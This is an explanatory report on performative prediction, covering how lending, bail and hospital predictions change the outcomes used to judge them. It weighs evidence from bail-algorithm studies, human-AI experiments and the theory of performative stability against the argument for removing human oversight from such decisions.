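# When AI decisions change the outcomes used to judge them: performative prediction and the accuracy case for removing human oversight

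## How a prediction can change the outcome that scores it

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a hospital estimates whether a patient will return within a month, and then acts on the estimate. That action can change the outcome the institution later uses to judge the estimate. This matters for AI because a common argument for removing people from such decisions relies on how well AI predicts cases whose outcomes were settled before anyone used it.

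Lending is the standard example. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The larger payments strain the borrower's budget, and the borrower defaults. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, begins with this case. The default counts as a correct prediction in the bank's records, but those records don't show whether the borrower would have defaulted without the higher rate.

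There is little doubt that credit scores affect the interest rates borrowers are charged. Experian's *What Is Risk-Based Pricing?* gives average rates on new-car loans in early 2026 of 4.55% for borrowers with the best scores and 16.01% for those with the worst. A note from the Federal Reserve (2025) also found that credit scores strongly predicted loan pricing, though much of the variation in rates remained unexplained.

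The link from price to default is looser. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 credit-card holders to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) found that cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The effect was larger for mortgages. *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (Fuster and Willen, 2017) found that halving the required payment cut the hazard of falling behind by about 55%. The size of the payment probably explains a good part of the gap. Changing a card's rate affects a borrower's cash much less than halving a mortgage payment does, and in the Mexican data a given loss of cash raised default by about the same amount whether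 it came from the card's terms or from losing a job.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, tested whether a lower credit score leads to more defaults. They used a scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. An inquiry just after the cut-off therefore lowers the score, while one just before it does not, even though the credit reports themselves are the same. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Default rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their records, but did not change among people with clean records. Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth used a March 2020 regulatory change to study the same question in an online lending marketplace, and they also found an effect, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*.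 The textbook account, in which a low score helps cause default, thus seems to hold for borrowers already in some trouble but may not hold for the rest.

### Accuracy before and after deployment

*Performativity* is the causal influence of a prediction, or of decisions based on it, on the outcome it predicts. This influence can change a model's accuracy once the model is in use. *Historical accuracy* is how well the model predicts outcomes recorded before it was in use. *Accuracy after deployment* is how well it predicts outcomes recorded while decisions follow its predictions. Without performativity or any other change in the world, the two would differ only by chance.

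Researchers mostly report accuracy in one of two ways. One is *discrimination*, usually measured by AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Suppose two borrowers who later defaulted had scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and two who repaid had scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher score in three of the four possible defaulter-repayer pairs (all but 0.3 against 0.4), so the AUC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

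A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each of 100 borrowers a 20% chance of default, about 20 of them should default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats calibration as the minimum requirement for a valid probabilistic forecast. This requirement is easy to meet, since a model that gives everybody the average default rate is perfectly calibrated even though it cannot rank borrowers by risk (its AUC is 0.5).

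Performativity can move AUC and calibration in opposite directions. Suppose a lender's model gives 100 borrowers a 10% risk of default and another 100 a 20% risk. In past records, 10 and 20 borrowers in these groups defaulted, so the model's forecasts are correct for both, and its AUC (counting ties as half) is 0.60. The lender then raises the interest rate for the riskier group, and five more of them default as a result. The AUC rises to 0.63, although the model's forecasts haven't changed. Calibration gets worse, because 25 people in the riskier group defaulted and the model forecast 20.

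The lender can restore calibration by correcting the forecast to 25%, but the outcomes are still harder to predict than before. The expected squared error in that group has risen from 0.16 to about 0.19 (0.25 × 0.75). Duarte and Fonseca find the same split for credit scores. A scorer has a reason to limit self-fulfilling defaults if the goal is accurate forecasts, but not if the goal is to separate defaulters from everyone else, because defaults caused by the score improve its measured performance on that goal.

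### Four routes from a prediction to the data

The lender's case shows the most direct route, in which the decision changes the person's outcome. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) contains a small model of a bank that lends to everyone above a cut-off score, where getting the loan shifts the chance of default by a fixed amount λ. The loan money can make default less likely, while the added debt can make it more likely, so the net effect λ could be positive or negative.

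*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions a partial remedy for the pricing version, which is to predict default conditional on the interest rate. But past lenders set rates according to risk, so their records include few safe borrowers at high rates and few risky ones at low rates. A model needs data from something like the Mexican trial to learn how the rate itself affects default.

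People also adapt to the rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this the harder problem in lending, where customers who learn what the model rewards change their payment patterns and the correlations in the old data no longer hold. Some people game the model by looking safer without becoming safer, some really do become safer, and others leave. In a stylised lending market in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), safer borrowers are more sensitive to price, so higher rates drive them away and leave the lender with a riskier pool to train its next model on, even if no individual's risk has changed.

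A decision can also determine which outcomes are recorded without changing any of them. A lender sees repayment only from applicants it accepted, and a court sees a defendant's conduct on release only if a judge releases him. This problem is called *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. A feature has value −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model may give the feature any weight from zero up to a ceiling, and the lender accepts applicants whose weighted score is not negative. Training on complete records would set the weight to zero, and the lender would accept everyone. But a model that starts with any positive weight accepts only the +1 group, all of whom repay, and retraining on those records pushes the weight to the ceiling. The lender keeps rejecting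 the other 90% and never collects the records that would reveal the error. This is not strictly performativity, since no outcome changes, but it corrupts the same measurement.

The remaining way a prediction can change its outcome requires wide adoption, so that use of the system changes the prices or institutions around it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of stock-price models, which inform traders and so affect the prices they predict. The price moves if most of the market follows such a model, but hardly at all if only one small trader does. A pilot with a few users could therefore go well without revealing this effect.

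However a prediction changes outcomes, it can make itself more likely to come true (a *self-fulfilling* prediction) or less likely (a *self-defeating* one). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of both. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, so the visitor clicks on it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers take that road and fill it.

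A self-defeating prediction can be useful. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that flag patients at high risk of readmission so that staff can follow them up and prevent it. With the earlier numbers, the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk and another 100 a 10% risk, and follow-up visits halve readmissions in the first group. Both groups then return at a rate of 10%, and the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The model now scores no better than chance, although using it prevented ten readmissions. The same review also describes a mortality model, where a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that might have prevented it. The resulting deaths would improve that model's score.

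Some changes in the data would happen even without the system. A recession raises defaults whatever model the bank uses, and a hospital's patient population ages. This is ordinary drift, and on a monitoring chart it looks the same as performativity because both appear as a change in accuracy. Telling them apart requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, for instance in similar branches that did not adopt it. Retraining on recent records corrects for drift, at least for a while, but when the model's own predictions are changing the outcomes, deploying the retrained model can change them again.

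### The idea before machine learning

Long before machine learning, economists worried that a forecast could change the outcome it predicted. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast published with enough authority and so change the outcome. He thought this separated forecasts of society from forecasts of nature. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case, which he called a "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example was a bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will fail.

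Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern's pessimism. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, all three held that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, because some forecast then equals the outcome it causes. They proved that such a forecast exists but, as Perdomo points out, did not say how to find it. A forecast that comes true also may not be desirable.

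The Lucas critique is probably the closest ancestor of the problem with AI decisions. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one government policy can break when the policy changes, because people had formed their expectations around the old one. Replacing human decision-makers with a model is also a policy change, and the model's data come from before that change. The better-known Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," covers the applicant who games a credit model but not the driver on the congested road, who manipulated nothing. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the driver's case to show that performativity is the wider idea.

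Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. Earlier writers had mostly considered a single forecast about a whole economy or electorate. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and those predictions can change people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes.

### The accuracy argument

The argument for removing people from decisions, which this report calls the accuracy argument, goes as follows.

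1. The AI predicts better than people do on past cases.
2. Its advantage persists once it decides at scale.
3. Predicting better means deciding better.

Therefore human judgement should be removed from these decisions.

Direct effects on outcomes threaten the second premise, because default at the new prices may differ from default at the old ones, and the third, because a model can become more accurate by doing harm or less accurate by doing good. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says that accuracy in such settings "can be a paradoxical notion". Even an accurate prediction of who will default may not show whose default a lender can prevent. In the Mexican trial, 36% of the newest cardholders defaulted, compared with 18% of the longest-standing ones, yet cutting the newest cardholders' interest rate had no effect on whether they defaulted. A bank that used a perfect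 ranking of risk to decide who should get cheaper credit would have given it first to people whose defaults it could not prevent.

Adaptation casts doubt on the second premise because the old correlations weaken once people respond to the rule. Wide adoption is a harder problem for that premise because historical records contain no period in which everybody used the system. It also casts some doubt on the third premise, since a route or a trade that is right for one user can be wrong once everyone chooses it.

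None of this refutes the second premise by itself, because that premise is that the AI is more accurate than people, and human decisions are performative too. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant and adds two points to the interest rate also causes defaults, and applicants have always tried to impress their interviewers. To defeat the premise, these effects would have to reduce the AI's accuracy so much more than they reduce people's that the AI loses its advantage. That could well happen where one rule replaces many officers who disagreed with one another, but it is an empirical question whose answer will vary by use. Ordinary drift also threatens the second premise, but it would do so even if people kept making the decisions.

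Selective labels affect even the first premise, which looks the safest of the three. A comparison on past cases can use only cases with a recorded outcome, and human decisions determined which cases have one. If a loan officer turned away an applicant whom the AI would have approved, no repayment record exists to show whether the officer or the AI was right.

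## Studies of past human decisions that support the accuracy argument

American bail hearings provide some of the best evidence that an algorithm could decide better than people. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law that decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Selective labels are a serious problem because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. But cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and researchers have used this to get around much of the problem.

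### Bail decisions in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law tells bail judges to consider only whether a defendant will appear in court, so the researchers built a model to predict that. They call a missed court date a "crime" for convenience, so their headline crime figures measure missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a date.

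Kleinberg and colleagues trained the model on the charges, criminal records and ages of released defendants. Its AUC was 0.707 on cases held back for testing. The researchers put little weight on this figure because even a model with a low AUC could improve on the decisions of judges who released people at random, while a model with a high AUC could not improve on those of judges who already ranked defendants perfectly by risk.

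The key question is whether the model ranks defendants better than the judges do. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the model's riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. These releases may be mistakes, but a judge who thinks jail does a lot of harm could also release such people knowing the risk.

To test whether judges released risky defendants because they predicted risk badly or because they tolerated more of it, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, judges hear whatever cases come in on their shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges rank defendants by risk, the extra defendants jailed by the second group should be the riskiest of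 those the first group released. All of these extra defendants could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

The same comparison shows how much these errors mattered. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, until the release rate matched that of the stricter judges. They knew every outcome, because a person in jail can't miss a court date and the records showed whether everyone else had missed one. The second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer missed dates than the most lenient fifth. Using the model to choose the same number of extra people to detain would have reduced missed dates by 20.1%. Averaged over all four stricter groups, using the model would have matched the judges' reduction with only 48.2% as many extra detentions.

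This is probably the most secure result in the paper, but it assumes that the lenient judges were not unusually good at noticing things the model could not see, such as a defendant's manner in court. If they were, some of the credit would belong to them. To check, the researchers trained a second model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released, and used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. These forecasts should have been too low if the lenient judges had this skill, but they closely matched the actual outcomes.

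### The simulated gains

The paper's best-known numbers come from a more ambitious exercise, in which the model ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails them strictly in that order. If the court released the same share of defendants as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If it instead kept the rate of missed dates the same, it could jail 41.8% fewer people.

These figures require guesses about people whom the model would release but the judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that each of them would have had the same outcome as similar defendants whom judges had released. This could be too optimistic. If judges saw, say, a gang tattoo that the data don't record, the people they jailed would be riskier than the seemingly similar people they released.

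Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested the worst case, in which every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The simulation kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of about 14% and 18%. This much of the gains remained because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the records for those people are complete.

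In a second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, the model's gains were smaller but still substantial. It could reduce the combined rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 18.8%, or jailing by 24.5%. These records did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

The judges' errors seem to come partly from inconsistency. The researchers trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, without data on who had missed court, and ranking defendants by that model's output also outperformed the judges. On average, the judges' departures from their usual pattern made their decisions worse.

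These studies strongly support the first premise of the accuracy argument, that AI predicts better than people on past cases. But Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that their figures are "not meant to suggest a policy in which algorithms actually make these decisions", and they expected courts to use the algorithm as an aid. They chose to study bail because the decision is supposed to depend on little besides prediction. In sentencing, a judge also has to weigh retribution, deterrence and remorse, and they thought it would be foolish to claim that a model improved sentencing just because it predicted reoffending better. The third premise, that predicting better means deciding better, is therefore much more plausible for bail than for most decisions.

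### Judges who override a risk score

No one in New York received advice from the researchers' model, though the judges did have a recommendation from a simple six-item checklist. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw each defendant's risk score along with a recommendation to release or detain, and could overrule the recommendation for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

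The researchers asked whether each judge did better or worse than the score alone would have done at the same release rate. Using the same rate avoids counting a judge as a worse predictor just for being more lenient than the score's designers. Angelova and colleagues credit this kind of comparison to the New York study and to a 2017 paper on selective labels led by Himabindu Lakkaraju, who also co-wrote the New York study.

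Because of selective labels, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how the researchers assumed the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To narrow this range, they again used the near-random assignment of cases. Used alone, the score would release everyone below some cut-off. Judges release different shares of those people, for example 80% or 95%, and the records show how many of the people each judge released were later arrested or missed court. The researchers plotted these results, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a judge who releases everyone below the cut-off, which gave an estimate of the misconduct rate under the score alone. The line usually did not have to go far beyond the data, because many judges already released nearly everyone below the cut-offs.

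By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the score. Their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15% of the usual rate. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. That figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half.

Even more surprisingly, the study estimates that releasing every defendant would have led to misconduct by 14.7% of them, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. This could be true only if the people the judges jailed were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. But the 14.7% figure has a standard error of one percentage point, and extending the line a different way gives 13.5%, so the exact gap is uncertain. The main result is more robust. At least 87%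 of judges still did worse than the score when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst about everyone beyond that point.

The other 10% of judges outperformed the score. They used the defendant's record in much the same way as their colleagues did and overrode the score about as often. The difference seems to be how they used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to bad news. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed.

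So the study supports the accuracy argument for the typical judge but not for every judge. It also tested human judgement under fairly unfavourable conditions. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions to the defendant. People with more time, or with more information about the case than the algorithm has, might do better.

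### Experiments on people working with AI

Laboratory studies can compare a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 such experiments. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 on the Hedges' g scale, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of performance. They still did better than people working alone, by 0.64.

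The average covers two opposite results. In its account of the review, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 on tasks where people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 on tasks where the AI was better. The accuracy argument is about the second group of tasks, where having a person in the loop made the results worse.

An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds much the same with newer systems. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with a pooled loss of 0.35 from 171 effect sizes, but better than people alone, with a pooled gain of 0.53 from 1,955. The results vary a lot, and about 94% of the variation in the first comparison reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one use. The kind of task accounts for some of this variation. The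 2024 review found losses in tasks where people made decisions and gains where they created content, according to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

The experiments may also underestimate how well people do when they have time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the original review and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have difficulty learning when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that provided it, though the evidence for this is tentative.

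These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about performativity. To score a person, an AI and a combination of the two on the same case, researchers generally need a correct answer that doesn't depend on who gives it, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. That is a sensible design, but it rules out the possibility that the decision changes the outcome.

### What the bail simulations hold fixed

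The New York simulation accounts for the most obvious effect of a decision by treating jailed defendants as unable to miss court. It changes the order in which the court jails people but keeps everything else as it was when judges were deciding. Police arrest the same people, prosecutors bring the same charges, and a released defendant with a given record is as likely to return to court as before.

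If a change to release decisions is small, the past behaviour of released defendants should be a good guide to their future behaviour. Suppose judges got a warning about the very riskiest defendants and always heeded it. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, jailing one more defendant in every hundred this way would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. Police and prosecutors would have little reason to work differently, and most defendants would never know about the warning.

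Full adoption is harder to judge because the decision would then follow from a few recorded facts, some of which other people control, such as the charge, which prosecutors choose. American courts introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1970s partly to make judges more consistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, note that the guidelines may simply have moved discretion to prosecutors, who decide what to charge and what plea deals to offer. If something similar happened with bail, a given charge would no longer mean what it meant in the training data.

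Police also affect who gets a bail hearing. The New York researchers left out 272,381 cases that never had one because officers had issued a ticket with a court date. Officers who disliked the algorithm's decisions could issue more or fewer of these tickets, which would change the mix of defendants it had to rank. Detention also makes conviction more likely and harms future employment, so some of the people the algorithm jailed would return to court with worse records than they would otherwise have had.

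Money bail raises a similar question about defendants. In New York, some released defendants had put up money they would lose if they didn't appear. When the simulation releases people whom a judge had held on bail they couldn't pay, it assumes they would behave like similar defendants who got out. It therefore also assumes that the court could find an amount that worked as well for them. These assumptions may not matter much, since money bail did not change defendants' conduct on release in recent research that Angelova and colleagues cite.

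Together, these effects would cancel the 24.7% reduction if they raised missed court dates by about a third among the people whom the algorithm released (1 ÷ 0.753 is 1.33). Under the worst-case assumption about jailed defendants, a rise of about 17% would be enough. Even the very large cut in card rates in the Mexican trial lowered default by only about 13% of its usual level, so a shift of a third seems unlikely to come from released defendants' own reactions alone. Changes in charging and policing are harder to quantify.

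Comparing lenient and strict judges can't provide that number. The comparison shows what happens when one judge jails more people than another while both work with the same police and prosecutors. If every judge changed at once, the police and prosecutors might respond in ways that differences between individual judges wouldn't show. Full adoption would also remove the differences between judges that make the comparison possible, and *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) argues that inconsistent human decisions give a model some of the variation it learns from.

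Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the advantage lasted over time. They trained the model on cases up to 2012 and tested it on the first five months of 2013, and the gains were at least as large as before. This suggests that the advantage survives ordinary drift, but judges were still making the decisions in 2013, so the test doesn't show whether it would last if the model made them.

The mid-Atlantic study comes closer to measuring accuracy after deployment. The city had been giving judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, so police, prosecutors and defendants had had about ten years to adapt to them, and the score still ranked defendants better than most judges did. The city had also updated its tool several times to keep up with changes in who was being arrested. The study therefore partly supports the second premise, that the advantage persists at scale. The support is limited because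 the scores were only advisory. Judges overruled more than half of the recommendations to detain, which gave other people less reason to adapt to the score than if it had been binding.

### Effects measured in use

Good evidence shows that algorithms change what judges do. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, researchers randomly chose 8 of 16 judges to receive guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to the recommendation itself, separate from the effect of the prediction behind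 it, perhaps because the recommendation changes what a judge risks by being lenient.

These are effects on decisions, however, and the New York simulation also predicts that more defendants would come to court or fewer would sit in jail. The researchers calculated its figures by assuming that judges would follow every recommendation. They said the real effect could be smaller if judges overruled the algorithm badly or larger if they overruled it well, and that it "cannot be known without experimental pilots".

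Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York study, wrote in 2021 that algorithms in criminal justice had "often proved less helpful than anticipated" and in many cases had done harm. Some were no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to correct. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame the way the algorithms were built, including a failure to consider how judges would respond, and still believe that a bad algorithm is easier to fix than a bad decision-maker. They may well be right, but a court that buys such a tool can't count on a 24.7% reduction in missed court dates. The surest way to find out the tool's effect is to introduce it in some randomly chosen courtrooms and compare them with the rest.

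## Mathematical results on a single deployed model

The New York simulation held people's behaviour fixed because nobody had data on how it would change. Researchers who study performativity mathematically instead assume that outcomes depend on a prediction in some regular way, then work out how accurate the prediction can be once people respond to it. The oldest such result, from 1954, is more encouraging than one might expect.

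### Forecasts that come true after publication

Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast of the share of drivers who will take a certain bridge. A higher forecast keeps more drivers away, so a forecast of p leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.5p. If the service forecasts 80%, only 40% of drivers take the bridge. A forecast of 53.3% is accurate, because the share it leads to is also 53.3%.

The 1954 theorem by Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani guarantees at least one forecast that comes true whenever the outcome has fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the proof as a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of outcomes starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it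 must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

If the curve is not continuous, it may never meet the diagonal. For example, if every driver takes the bridge when the forecast is below half and none does otherwise, no forecast comes true. The curve can also meet the diagonal more than once. In Merton's bank run, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival could each come true, so accuracy alone gives a forecaster no reason to publish the one that saves the bank.

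### The distribution map

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the *distribution map*, which extends this idea from a single forecast to a model that scores many people. It takes a model's parameters θ (the numbers set during training) and returns D(θ), the distribution of outcomes and features (recorded characteristics such as income) that results from deploying that model. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

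A model's *performative risk* is its expected error on D(θ), the data that its deployment produces. The *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *stable* model has the lowest error of any available model on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because the test for stability compares all models on the data from just one of them, and another model could have lower error on the data that its own deployment would produce.

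An example from the 2020 paper, with numbers filled in, illustrates the difference. Borrowers fall into two equally large groups, labelled x = +1 and x = −1, and repayment counts as a success. The model predicts a success probability of 0.5 + tx, where t is its only parameter. The true probability is 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.25t)x. If the model predicts 50% for everyone (t = 0), 60% of the +1 group and 40% of the −1 group succeed. Raising a group's prediction by ten percentage points raises its success rate by 2.5 points, perhaps because the lender offers the group better terms. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

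A lender with records from t = 0 would fit t = 0.1, which has an error of 0.240 on those records. Deploying the model moves the success rates to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model then underestimates the gap between the groups, but its error drops to 0.235 because outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are further from 50%. Repeated retraining gives t = 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at 0.133, where the predictions match the outcomes they cause.

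| t | Predicted success (x = +1 / −1) | Actual success (x = +1 / −1) | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 60% / 40% | 62.5% / 37.5% | 0.235 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% / 36.7% | 63.3% / 36.7% | 0.232 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70% / 30% | 65% / 35% | 0.230 |

Historical accuracy therefore understated accuracy after deployment in this case. If higher predictions had lowered success, the first trained model's error would have risen from 0.240 to 0.245 instead.

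### When retraining settles

Retraining settled quickly in the example because the groups reacted only mildly. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities.

The distribution map has *sensitivity* ε if changing the model's parameters by some amount moves the data by at most ε times that amount. The researchers measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, ε is 0.25.

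*Strong convexity*, γ, means that the error, plotted against the parameters, forms a bowl whose slope steepens at a rate of at least γ as one moves away from the bottom. *Smoothness*, β, limits how much that slope can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The theorem is that if ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

The proof starts with an institution changing its deployed model by a distance d. This moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the error at the old best model by at most βεd. Because the error curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the new best model is at most βεd/γ from the old one. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes shrink toward zero. In the lending example γ and β are both 2, so each round cuts the distance to the stable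 model to a quarter.

The number of deployments needed depends heavily on sensitivity. Getting a thousand times closer to the stable model takes five rounds if εβ/γ is 0.25, ten if it is 0.5, and about 135 if it is 0.95. Each round requires deploying a model and waiting for the outcomes. If defaults take two years to appear, even five rounds take a decade, and ordinary drift would change the data in the meantime. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish updating a model from deploying it. An institution can update the parameters as often as it likes on data it already has, and only deployment changes the data distribution.

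The guarantee is weaker when samples are limited. Sensitivity must be below half of γ/β, and the required sample size grows very fast with the number of recorded features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the required sample size by roughly 2,000 (2¹¹). This is the worst case, and a far smaller sample may be enough for real data.

### What fails without each condition

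Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining never settles because one condition is missing. In the case without strong convexity, the error is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The error is lowest at θ = −1 when the outcome is positive and at θ = 1 when it is negative. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because the error has no curvature to keep θ near the middle.

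A kink in the error function, which violates smoothness, can cause the same problem. In the paper's example, retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −1/(2ε), so a weaker reaction (a smaller ε) produces wider swings.

Retraining can fail when the outcome is too sensitive to the forecast. Suppose a forecast θ causes a price of 1 + εθ, and the forecaster uses each new price as the next forecast. With ε = 0.5, the forecasts approach 2, which is correct. With ε = 1, forecasts that start at 0 go to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and no forecast is ever correct. With ε above 1, a correct forecast exists again, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it unless they start exactly there.

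These cases prove that retraining can fail when the conditions are not met, but it often succeeds without them too. The researchers simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a public credit dataset on ten features. Applicants could change three of these, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when such changes were hard to make, but did not settle when they were very easy. Only the lowest of the four sensitivities tested met the theorem's condition. In a run with fairly strong gaming, accuracy stayed close to 70%. This mildly supports the accuracy argument, but the researchers chose how applicants would react and assumed that gaming did not change their actual chance of default.

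A further theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the error changes as the data change. A lender who keeps retraining therefore ends up close to the best achievable model when people react weakly. Finding the optimal model directly is harder, because performative risk may not be bowl-shaped even when all the conditions for retraining hold, and because the lender sees outcomes only under models it has deployed.

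A lender can, however, test whether its model is stable by retraining on current data and checking whether any other model performs better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them. The data from the lender who kept rejecting 90% of good applicants never contradicted its model either.

### Learning and steering

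In the lending example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one lowers the error from 0.232 to 0.230. To see where such a gain comes from, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk in two. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement. Then:

Performative risk of θ = error of θ on φ's data + (error of θ on its own data − error of θ on φ's data)

An institution can reduce the error on current data by predicting that data better (*learning*). It can reduce the term in brackets by changing people or outcomes so that they become easier to predict (*steering*).

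In the example, the optimal model's whole gain over the stable model comes from steering. On data collected under the stable model, the optimal model's predictions of 70% and 30% are too extreme, and its error would be 0.2367, worse than the stable model's 0.2322. But deploying it pushes the groups further apart, to 65% and 35%, which lowers its error by 0.0067 to 0.2300. This lower error comes with a worse outcome for the weaker group, whose repayment rate falls from 40% when everyone gets the same prediction to 36.7% under the stable model and 35% under the optimal one. The gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 26.7 and then to 30, while the average repayment rate stays at 50%.

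The optimal model is also miscalibrated, by five points for each group. An auditor who noticed this might recommend retraining, which would set t to 0.15 and cut the error on the existing records to 0.2275. But once the lender deployed the retrained model, the groups would move closer together and the error would rise to 0.231, slightly higher than before retraining. An institution that cared only about accuracy after deployment would keep the miscalibrated model.

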